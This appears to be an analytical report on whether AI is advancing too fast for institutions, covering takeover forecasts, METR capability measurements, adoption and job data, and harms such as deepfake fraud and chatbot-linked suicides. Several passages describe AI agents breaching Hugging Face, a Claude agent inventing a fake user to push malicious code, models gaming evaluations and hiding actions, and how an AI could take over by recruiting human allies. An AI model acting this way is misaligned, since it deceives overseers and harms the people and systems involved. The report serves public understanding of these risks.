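By September Amodei thought the time to act had come, because of the speed-up in AI research and the Hugging Face incident. The damage from the incident worried him less than what agents with the same misalignment but greater ability could do. He fears that within six to twelve months a swarm of such agents could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks that even one or two extra years, if researchers spent them on alignment, could greatly reduce the risk. In his November essay he argues that the chance of disaster depends on how carefully developers train and inspect their models, and on whether they are willing, or obliged, to hold one back. He therefore rejects the comparison of building AI to rolling dice, where the odds are fixed.

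Paul Christiano began this year's Hinton Lectures, held in Toronto from 9 to 11 November (AI Safety Foundation, *The Hinton Lectures™ 2026*), by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). Christiano once led alignment research at OpenAI, later worked on AI safety for the US government, and joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September. By a takeover, he means that AI systems would decide what happens on Earth as people do now, and that a president who tried to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He puts the chance of this happening within those three years at "something like a coin flip" if developers build AI as fast as they can. He hopes governments will reduce that chance by slowing development.

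Christiano's figures for the coming year are smaller. He puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 10%, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*. Wilkins (2026), in *OpenAI Board Member Warns Public They Could Be "Dead or Enslaved"*, quotes him as saying "maybe 20 percent" for a wider category that includes collateral damage. These figures are one expert's judgements, not calculations. Christiano wants more drastic action than the letter or Amodei asks for. According to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, he would slow down immediately, "not training GPT-7, not training bigger, smarter models", until the means exist to slow down later.

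Hinton, who shared the stage, said that for most of his career he and his colleagues had assumed it would be good if neural networks became more intelligent than people. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he now thinks superintelligence is closer than he ever believed and that nobody knows how to keep it under control. Later that month, he told Kennedy to expect an AI "Chernobyl" (*'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, Kennedy, 2026).

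### Fast progress, and AI that speeds it up

Hardly anyone in this debate disputes the first premise. The broadest statement of agreement is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), part of a series that governments set up after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations nominated members of the panel that reviewed the drafts. Hinton and Narayanan were senior advisers and Kapoor was one of the writers, so people on both sides of the dispute contributed to the report, though it doesn't necessarily represent the views of any one of them.

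Bengio and colleagues found that AI had kept improving, especially in mathematics, coding and working without supervision. Agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. The same systems still had trouble counting objects in a picture. Those figures are from February 2026 and describe models that companies have since replaced.

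The experts left the second premise open. They considered it plausible that by 2030 progress would stall, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI began to speed up AI research. They recommended no policy but described an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too early may entrench measures that don't work, and one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

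Since then the evidence for self-acceleration has grown, but it is easily overstated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic said its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight. If code takes up about a third of an engineer's work, as Narayanan supposes, and AI does 80% of that third instantly while nothing else changes, the engineer finishes the whole job only about 1.4 times as fast. To accelerate research dramatically, AI has to take over the other two thirds as well, including the choice of what to try next.

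*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a long paper by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse (2025), starts from trends in computing. The computing power behind the biggest training runs was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better methods were cutting the computation needed for a given result by a factor of three each year. The cost of running a model of a given quality was falling about tenfold a year, while the hardware available for running models was growing 2.5-fold. If companies put all of these last two gains into running more copies, the number of equally able "AI researchers" would grow 25-fold a year. That is an increase of 2,400%, about 600 times the 4% or so by which human research effort grows each year.

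That comparison matters little while AI contributes little to research, because 25 times a very small amount is still small. They think AI will likely do as much research as people do within two decades, and possibly well within one, at which point the comparison would become extremely important.

To estimate the effect on technology as a whole, MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow a model from growth economics. In this model, the growth rate of technology is proportional to research effort raised to the power 0.75, divided by the existing level of technology raised to the power 2.4. The first exponent is below one because researchers duplicate each other's work, so a hundred times the effort brings progress only about thirty times as fast. The model divides by the existing level of technology because people find the easy ideas first. When effort grows by 4% a year, technology improves by a steady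 1.25% a year (0.75 × 4 ÷ 2.4). Research effort would have to rise about 600-fold to fit a century of such progress into ten years. In their *conservative* scenario, in which training runs stop growing and AI never sets off a self-improvement loop, research effort rises ten-million-fold in the decade after AI matches human researchers.

The argument's weak point is its assumption that AI reasoning can replace physical work. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that drug trials, laboratory equipment and sequential experiments would slow progress. They answer that AI could design better experiments, reuse old data and replace some physical tests with simulations. But in a footnote they try a different equation, in which each extra researcher helps less than the last because the remaining work must be done in sequence. The same ten-million-fold increase then yields only slightly more than a tenfold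 speed-up, and the case "no longer seems clear". This equation puts Narayanan and Kapoor's point about clinical trials in mathematical form, and nobody has tested which equation is right.

AI research itself may escape some of these limits, because much of it happens on computers. MacAskill and Moorhouse think there is a roughly even chance that automated research would start a software feedback loop, in which better AI writes better AI without needing more hardware. The loop sustains itself only if each doubling of research effort at least doubles the software's performance, and this has to hold over many doublings. If the first generation of AI doubles the performance of the next, but the second improves its successor by only a factor of 1.5, progress speeds up briefly and then slows. They compare this with the Xerox 914 photocopier of 1959, which presumably helped Xerox's engineers a little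 in designing later copiers but did not lead to runaway progress.

Their estimates are a reason to prepare during the next ten or twenty years. They don't by themselves support the much earlier dates that Amodei and Christiano give, which depend on how one interprets the events of the past few months.

### What training rewards

Christiano helped create reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that made chatbots polite and useful. People rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers they rate highly. Developers train agents similarly, on tasks that a program can score. Both methods reinforce whatever scores well, so a trick that fools the rater or the program is reinforced just as honest work is. According to Field, Hinton and Christiano described RLHF as a temporary band-aid rather than a cure.

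Theorists had long thought that such training might lead agents to evade human control, gather resources and hide what they had done, because these are useful ways to get a high score. Christiano said in a September statement that recent incidents had shown this was more than theoretical, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *OpenAI新董事严厉警告* (2026). In Toronto he mentioned a test in which a Claude agent invented a second user to help persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code.

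Developers also struggle to tell whether they have succeeded. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. Narrow training can also have wide effects. In BetaKit's *The Hinton Lectures return as AI's safety cracks widen*, the researcher Owain Evans describes a language model that praised dictators and offered malicious advice after a little narrow training, an effect he calls emergent misalignment.

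This is good evidence for the premise as worded, since developers can't reliably make models behave as intended. It is much weaker evidence that a more capable model would try to take over. Christiano said that the past few months had brought roughly what he would expect to see shortly before something very bad happened. But one would also expect much of it if AI were an ordinary technology with immature safety engineering, and Narayanan and Kapoor see deception in those terms.

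Some critics think the idea of AI "going rogue" is confused. Archer and Suhendra (2026), in *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue*, argue that the standard story requires a system intelligent enough to defeat humanity but too stupid to notice that its instructions have become absurd. A person whose plan keeps going wrong can step back and ask whether it made sense, but Archer and Suhendra say a language model can't, because it only extends a "plot" that its users and training have already set in motion. They therefore read the Hugging Face breach as a sign of the limits of AI's generality, not as a rebellion. They do think AI poses real risks.

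Archer and Suhendra's warning about language is useful. When Amodei describes the agents at Hugging Face as a "fanatically devoted collective", he suggests that they have loyalties and a common cause, which may not be needed to explain a software fault. But the breach is real under either description, and a system that can break into another company's computers is dangerous because it can't recognise when to stop. If Archer and Suhendra are right, agents are harder to trust with loosely worded tasks.

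Archer and Suhendra's argument is stronger against the extreme scenario, where it implies that a truly general intelligence would question a ruinous goal. It might, but it might also keep the goal after questioning it, as reflective people have often done with terrible plans. Hinton replied in Toronto that being intelligent and wanting what we want are very different things. Archer and Suhendra would need to show that being intelligent leads to wanting what we want.

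### Competition, and the charge of self-interest

Axios compares the AI laboratories' position to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would both prefer that they both develop AI carefully rather than quickly. If one is careful, the other can gain the market by hurrying, and if one hurries, the other loses the market by being careful. Each therefore has a reason to hurry whatever the other does, and both end up with the outcome they wanted to avoid. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that a race can lower standards both by letting the most reckless company or country pull ahead and by leading more conscientious ones to cut corners to keep up.

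Christiano thinks it would be especially dangerous if an adversary obtained the important technology before the United States concluded that further development was unsafe. The United States would then have to choose between continuing anyway and stopping alone.

Competition doesn't always stop companies from acting safely, though. Amodei describes a "race to the top" in which Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. Those companies then take more interest in the practice. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has also delayed training its next model. Such steps help to the extent that safety attracts recruits or customers, but they can't be enough where a safeguard makes a company lose its lead and brings it no benefit. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that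 companies race when others bear the consequences, and that regulation ends such races. They disagree with Christiano and Amodei mainly about how much damage the race could do before then.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. He meant that an industry shapes the rules for its own benefit, often by making them too costly for smaller rivals. There are some grounds for suspicion. Anthropic has recently sold shares to the public, and Quartz observed that Amodei's essay of January 2026 also reads as a "positioning statement". Willison notes that Anthropic didn't sign a rival open letter supporting open models, and that Amodei wants a crackdown on industrial-scale distillation, the practice of training a cheaper model on the answers of a better one. If governments did as Amodei asks, some of Anthropic's competitors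 would suffer.

Other parts of the plan would be odd choices for a company trying to protect itself. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and that a company that complies with AI legislation should still be liable for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz suspects the opposite bias to the one Sacks sees. He thinks Amodei has to claim that good practice can make the risks very small, because otherwise Anthropic could not justify racing towards superintelligence.

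The warnings don't come only from people who would profit from them. Hinton left the industry in 2023. Christiano sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, and Wilkins thinks this undermines him, since someone who believed such things would try to shut the company down. But Gibbs (2026), in *AI accident is most likely reason you will die*, quotes Christiano's view on joining that the industry, "including OpenAI", was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, which a company would be unlikely to advertise. Self-interest is a good reason to examine the details of a proposed law, especially who has to pay and which firms are exempt, but it doesn't determine whether the premises are true.

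### Irreversible harm and windows that close early

People could recover from most harms that AI might cause. A botnet of the kind Amodei describes would do enormous damage, but engineers could eventually clean up the infected machines. An engineered pandemic would cause deaths that nothing could reverse, even if society recovered. The case for acting urgently on misuse therefore doesn't depend on AI systems going rogue. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

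Another irreversible misuse of AI is to seize power. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to arise before that of an AI takeover, because an AI can overthrow a government more easily with willing human helpers who already hold some power. Once a small group controlled both the country and its most capable AI, nobody else could use that AI to restore the balance of power.

A takeover by AI is irreversible by definition. Narayanan and Kapoor rely on withholding power from capable systems, but Christiano's second lecture describes how a takeover could happen even while people control access. An AI system working against a government could recruit human allies and exploit quarrels between people who already distrust each other. If the government then took drastic steps to shut it down, the public might not know whether the problem was the AI or an abuse of power by officials or technology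 companies. People have to agree that there is an emergency before they can act together to shut a system down. The argument is plausible, but it assumes a system capable enough at persuasion and strategy to do all this undetected, so it depends on the first two premises.

Even people who accept all this might prefer to wait and let AI solve the remaining problems, if it soon becomes far more capable than we are and does what we want. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that some problems can wait. There is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will find in a few years, or in planning much for nanotechnology now. But they give three reasons why some opportunities will be gone by the time such help arrives.

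The first reason is **precedent**. Governments are now deciding the norms for autonomous weapons, and early rules tend to last. The last major agreement on outer space, for example, has stayed effectively unchanged for nearly 60 years.

Another reason is **time lags**. Negotiators need years to agree a treaty, officials need years to learn a subject, and voters can't replace a leader mid-crisis just because technology has sped up. Even in the COVID-19 pandemic, the US regulator held a key meeting on the Pfizer vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because it must give 15 days' notice.

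The third reason is a **veil of ignorance**, meaning that nobody yet knows which country will lead in superintelligence. For now, each country would gain from a promise that the winner will share, because most people would rather have a guaranteed 20% of the world's power and resources than a 20% chance of all of it. The winner would have no reason to sign such a deal afterwards. Almost everyone can likewise support limits on power within a country as long as nobody knows who would lose by them. AI researchers also have limited time to act, because they can refuse to work for reckless companies only until AI does their jobs.

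MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century happening ten times faster to show how acceleration affects decisions. The Cuban Missile Crisis then lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought that a 24-hour deadline would have led to a much riskier choice.

Amodei makes the same complaint about legislatures in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, comparing their pace to that of Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. But governments can move quickly when alarmed. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, and the Trump administration promptly took on what Axios calls an unprecedented role as gatekeeper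 to the industry. So the sixth premise is too strong if it means that nothing useful can happen fast. An administration can hold up a product within weeks, but a slowdown would require trained inspectors, a tested method of verification and a treaty with China, which it can't produce that quickly.

### Earlier alarms

People who have heard many warnings about AI may reasonably ask how the earlier ones turned out. The most famous failure is Hinton's 2016 forecast about radiologists, which had a five-year timeline. He now admits he was wrong and says his timing was off by about a factor of three, according to Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?*. That would move the date to 2031, so the corrected forecast could still come true, though the profession has grown so far. Hinton inferred what would happen to a profession from how good he thought the software would become, an inference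 Narayanan and Kapoor warn against. His views on whether people can control very capable AI don't depend on that inference, although his dates deserve some suspicion.

The 2023 call for a pause is a closer comparison. The industry did not pause, its models became far more capable, and the disaster that some supporters feared has not happened. That is evidence against predictions of catastrophe within three years. It is weaker evidence about the present danger because, as Amodei points out, the models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of significant deception or cyberattacks. The theoretical warning about agents that cheat and cover their tracks to get a high score has held up better. For years no such systems existed, but developers have now seen this behavior on a small scale in their own tests.

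Christiano's latest forecast will be hard to score. If he is right that the chance of serious disruption within a year is 20%, there is still an 80% chance that the year will pass without it. Someone who thinks the true annual risk is equally likely to be 20% or 1% should lower their probability for the higher figure from 50% to about 45% after one year without serious disruption, and to about 35% after three.

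## Is AI changing society slowly enough for institutions to adapt?

The two views differ most sharply on timing, and leaders can check much of that disagreement against what has already happened. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can hold even if models improve very rapidly, as long as adoption and social change stay slow. The argument for acting early requires both rapid progress and some way for a capable model to do serious harm before institutions have adapted.

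### How long a task AI can complete

The best-known measure of capability comes from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems. METR gives agents tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times skilled professionals on most of the same tasks. For each agent, it then fits a curve relating how long a task takes a person to the agent's chance of completing it. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. If an agent completes nearly all ten-minute tasks, half of the two-hour tasks and very few that take a day, its time horizon is two hours.

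METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that people often misread a two-hour time horizon. The two hours measure a task's difficulty by how long a person would need to do it, and the AI agent is usually several times faster. That person is new to the project, like a freelancer, and needs longer than a colleague who already knows it. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to its horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

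METR's first analysis, in March 2025, found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, or growing a little over threefold a year. METR's researchers published their latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the doubling time is now about 3.6 months, which works out at tenfold a year, and that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

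The one-week figure is rough. In May METR warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable with the tasks it then had. METR (2026) had only about 230 tasks, ranging from one second to more than 20 hours, with none over 30 hours. The resulting error was often a factor of two in either direction. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help.

METR's time horizon trend is more trustworthy than any single point on it. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the blogger ErnestScribbler redid the analysis to allow for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people. Individual horizons could move by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time always moved by less than 10%. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks,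 so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. This makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it doesn't explain away the recent progress, which is well beyond the 30-minute mark.

Much of AI's improvement comes from better methods rather than bigger computers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in capabilities in recent years. He reports that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had typically overestimated the number. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) independently estimated the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. At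 that rate, a model that needs $60 million of computing today would need $10 million in a year and less than $2 million a year later.

Governments have time to notice a new data centre, which is slow to build and hard to hide, but a better training method may be known only to the company that found it. An official who tracked AI by counting chips would have missed much of the past two years' progress. Chips still matter, and Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

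### Work that is easy to check

Most of METR's tasks are verifiable, meaning a computer can tell whether an attempt has succeeded. AI does best on this kind of work, and the mathematics of autumn 2026 shows how much it can do. Retraction Watch reported in October that OpenAI had posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on the 6th, with solutions or progress on 372 problems, and had withdrawn three the next day over a sign error. According to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt, so it made headway on roughly one in eleven. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, followed in November.

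When AI's answers are easy to check, developers can practically train it on large numbers of scored attempts, and users can discard its failures. Succeeding once in eleven attempts is impressive in mathematics, where a failed proof does little harm, but would be disastrous in surgery.

Open-ended work has no such check. A researcher has to decide which question is worth asking, what evidence would settle it, and when to give up and start again. They may not know for months whether those decisions were good. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents cope with this, using two papers that people had written but not yet published so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other looked for a way to detect when the data in a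 table no longer resembles the data a model is used to.

The team, whose project is called CRUX, gave each paper's central question to an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, extra computing power for experiments, and access to the open web. The papers' original authors then graded its work as they would a submission to a leading conference, on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). They gave its work on one question a 2 and its work on the other a 1.

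The agents were good engineers. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers, and the team had to fix only one technical fault for them. Most of the collaborators the team surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The graders found the agents' initial ideas reasonable, but the agents lacked judgement. One planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both had to send their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the human graders later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than trying something else. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

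Two papers are a tiny sample. The graders knew that AI had written what they were reading, and might have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the core team are also known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, as they point out. But when the team repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, the model failed in much the same ways. They couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because the company had deliberately limited the model's ability to do frontier AI research.

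The team planned further runs with newer models, but in November Kapoor and colleagues were still citing these first results. Other people's tests of later models suggest that the gap remains but may be narrowing. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. The two findings are hard to reconcile, but the second is a real improvement.

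Ordinary office work has produced similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from METR's measure with data OpenAI and Google released on AI use inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

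Kapoor and colleagues describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They may be right, but AI could still be improving steadily at both. Leaders who hear that AI still lacks judgement should ask how its judgement compares with a year ago.

### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

AI research contains both kinds of work, so the distinction matters for recursive self-improvement. In November METR published an assessment of Anthropic, after getting unusual access to the company. As summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR mainly found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to the research probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

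Outsiders can't check this properly. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the material could help other developers. METR adds that much of this evidence was open to more than one interpretation.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a similar number for a much narrower question, based on a small experiment that anyone could repeat. Participants spent eight hours making a training program run faster, some with Fable 5 and some with the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. But a program's speed is among the easiest research results to check, and the experiment was a pilot.

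People draw opposite conclusions from a doubling. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The CRUX researchers expect bottlenecks. They argue in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that the parts of the work that stay slow limit the speed of the whole, as they do for an engineer who hands over only the coding. If half of AI research were easy to check, speeding up that half a hundredfold would make the whole 1.98 times as fast, and no further improvement in that half could make the whole more than twice as fast.

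So a twofold speed-up could be the start of a rapid increase, or it could be close to the limit. If there is a limit, repeated measurements should show the speed-up levelling off, provided companies let someone take those measurements and publish the results.

### Who uses AI, and for how much

Official figures show that AI use is growing quickly among EU businesses, but most still don't use it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, found that 20% of EU businesses with ten or more employees used AI in 2025, up from 13.5% the year before. The share was about 55% among large businesses and 17% among small ones. Eurostat counts a business as a user if it uses at least one of the technologies on its list, so these figures don't distinguish a bakery that uses a chatbot to write advertisements from an insurer that has rebuilt its claims department around AI.

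Estimates of how many firms use AI depend heavily on how the question is worded. In its regular business survey, the US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they had recently used AI to produce goods or services, and by the autumn of 2025 roughly one in ten said yes. The Bureau then began asking about use in any business function, and the share rose to roughly one in six, probably mostly because of the new wording.

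These figures are about a year old, which is a long time in AI, and they predate the agents that reached the public in 2026. They also provide little information about how deeply firms use AI, such as how many working hours involve it, which decisions it makes without a person's approval, and whether firms have changed their jobs and procedures because of it.

Historians and sociologists of technology tend to find this pattern familiar. How to Think About Technology's *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), a talk by a scholar in the field, describes adoption as a social process in which people hear about a tool, watch early users, try it, and keep it only if it helps. It calls this pattern for generative AI "totally normal, and boring even". That description fits what we know about deep use better than it fits first trials, since the share of EU businesses using AI grew by nearly half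 in a single year. Institutions that must respond to first use, such as a school whose pupils all discover chatbots in the same term, have much less time than those that respond to reorganised industries.

### What has happened to jobs

If AI were having a large effect on society, it would probably show up early in employment, and it may have begun to. The United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend would predict, according to a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US that Axios described in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs, and names AI as a possible cause.

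The Bank of Korea found in October 2025 that the number of jobs held by South Koreans aged 15 to 29 had fallen by about 211,000 over three years, with nearly all of the loss in industries highly exposed to AI. People in their fifties gained about as many jobs over the same period, most of them also in highly exposed industries. One explanation is that AI can do much of what a beginner does but less of what an experienced colleague does.

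Neither study shows that AI caused the losses. "Exposed" means that AI could do much of the work, but an exposed firm may not use it at all. The American decline also began in April 2023, when GPT-4 was a month old and few firms could have replaced workers with it, but interest rates had risen sharply and technology companies were cutting staff they had hired during the pandemic. The 1.5 million figure also depends on the assumption that white-collar work would otherwise have kept growing at its old pace. Comparing similar firms that did and didn't adopt AI would provide better evidence, by showing whether junior hiring fell further in those that used it most.

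Even so, a shortfall in hiring deserves attention because existing institutions are poorly equipped to notice it. Redundancy law and unemployment insurance deal mainly with people who lose jobs, and layoff counts don't include graduates who never find a first job. But the shortfall is still small, at about 1% of all American jobs, so on this evidence there is time to improve the statistics and test some remedies.

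### Where slow adoption gives no protection

Slow adoption gives institutions time to adapt only if the dangers also depend on widespread adoption. A developer is the first user of its own model, and it can start without purchasing approval, an outside regulator's permission or a retrained workforce. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a graded task, before any customer was involved. If AI research accelerates, it will do so inside a few companies whose staff are already the world's keenest users of AI, however slowly other businesses adopt it.

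Criminals can also start using new AI capabilities before institutions are ready. In an earlier CRUX experiment, described in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), an agent developed a simple iPhone app and published it in Apple's App Store with one avoidable human intervention. The researchers warned app stores to prepare for spam, since agents may soon submit apps in large numbers. A spammer could start using such an agent immediately, while the app store would have to design new checks, train reviewers and deal with complaints from honest developers.

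Attackers also gain more than most people from AI that is capable but unreliable. A fraudster who sends 10,000 messages can tolerate 9,990 failures, but a hospital can't use a system that prescribes the wrong drug one time in a hundred. AI has also improved fastest at verifiable tasks, such as breaking into a computer, where the attacker either gets in or doesn't. It has improved much less at open-ended work that involves hundreds of people, such as running a hospital safely while replacing its old software.

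Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow diffusion doesn't protect against misuse. But attackers face bottlenecks too, so there are good reasons to doubt that they will always be ahead. Someone who steals money online needs accounts to receive it and people to launder it, and someone who wants to make a biological weapon needs materials, equipment and practical skill that a chatbot can't provide. These limits are stronger for some crimes than for others, and they do little to stop an attacker who only wants to destroy data.

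Defenders can also get the better model first. A company that finds its new system is good at discovering security flaws can delay the public release and let the makers of important software use it in the meantime. Defenders can verify a flaw as easily as attackers can, so the same progress helps both, and with a head start of a few months, defenders could fix many flaws before any criminal looked for them.

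But organizations still have to install the repairs, which can take months. Suppose a software company uses early access to find a flaw and issues an update on 10 March. Criminals use AI to compare the old and new versions and identify the flaw by 12 March. A bank has already installed the update by then, but a hospital first has to check that its scanners and drug pumps will still work. It installs the update on 1 June, more than eleven weeks after the criminals learned how to get in. Early access shortens that period only if the hospital also gets the money and staff to update faster, or if the software company helps it before announcing the repair.

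## What harm has AI done so far, and how severe has it been?

AI has already contributed to thefts, deaths, break-ins and a wrongful detention, but to very different degrees. Some of these harms could hardly have happened without AI, while in others criminals used it for one step of a plan that might have worked anyway. The size of a loss is a poor guide to how much AI contributed. AI probably contributed less to the largest theft described below, of about $6.3 billion, than it did to a video call scam that cost an engineering firm $25 million.

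### Fraud and false images

An employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British firm, received an email about a secret payment and suspected a trick. Then, in early 2024, the employee joined a video call with what looked like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. Fraudsters had faked all of them with AI, but the call overcame the employee's doubts, and the employee sent the money in 15 transfers.

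Official loss figures are much larger, but they don't show how much AI has added to fraud. For 2024, the FBI counted $16.6 billion in reported losses to internet crime, and the US Federal Trade Commission counted $2.95 billion in reported losses to impostors, such as people posing as a bank or a government office. Both totals combine AI-assisted fraud with ordinary scam emails and phone calls, and they overlap because the agencies share complaints. Victims often can't tell whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, and many never report the crime.

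Some impersonators want access as well as money. The World Internet Conference notes that since April 2025 the FBI has documented messages in which AI-generated voices pose as senior American officials to get into accounts or obtain sensitive information. Victims can't recover disclosed information the way they can sometimes recover a payment by reporting it quickly to their bank.

False images can do lasting harm even when no money is involved. In 2023, pupils at a school in Almendralejo, Spain, used a commercial app to turn ordinary photographs of female classmates into fake nudes, which then circulated in messaging groups. More than 20 girls came forward, and a juvenile court later gave 15 pupils a year's probation. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use the case to show that AI can harm a child who has never used it, so safeguards designed for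 users' welfare would not have helped her. They classified 1,331 publicly reported incidents involving children and found that psychological harm and harm to dignity were especially common. The failures they recorded were more often in how people used, deployed or supervised AI than in the model itself.

The effect of political fakes is less certain. Before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, a fake video showed Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. The platform removed it after complaints, and Connolly won, though the video might have lost her some votes. A similar fake just before a very close election could change the result, and a later correction would not reverse it.

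### Deaths linked to chatbots

In 2024 a fourteen-year-old boy died by suicide after several months of talking with a persona on Character.AI, a chatbot service. Jiao and colleagues record the case as a loss of life and identify the main failure as a design that led him to rely on the chatbot or treat it as a person. They add that the service had no procedure for directing him to crisis support. They note that their classification records an association and does not prove a cause. The boy's mother sued Character.AI and Google, which agreed in January 2026 to a settlement that would end the lawsuit without a finding about what caused the death.

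The parents of a sixteen-year-old who died in April 2025 allege that ChatGPT discouraged their son from confiding in his family and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. Both accounts of what ChatGPT said could be accurate, since the conversations went on for months and the quality of a chatbot's advice can vary greatly from day to day.

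It is very hard to establish how many such deaths chatbots have caused. About 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year worldwide. At that rate, if a chatbot had 800 million users and no effect on their risk of suicide, we would still expect about 72,000 of them to die by suicide in a year, and some would have discussed it with the chatbot. Transcripts of such conversations are therefore weak evidence of how many deaths chatbots have caused. But if chatbots raised the suicide rate among those users by just 1%, they would cause about 720 deaths a year, too few to stand out in national statistics. They might also prevent some deaths by persuading people to get help. The public evidence indicates that some chatbots have responded dangerously to vulnerable people, and that some of those people have died. The lawsuits are usually about whether they would otherwise have lived.

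### Cyberattacks

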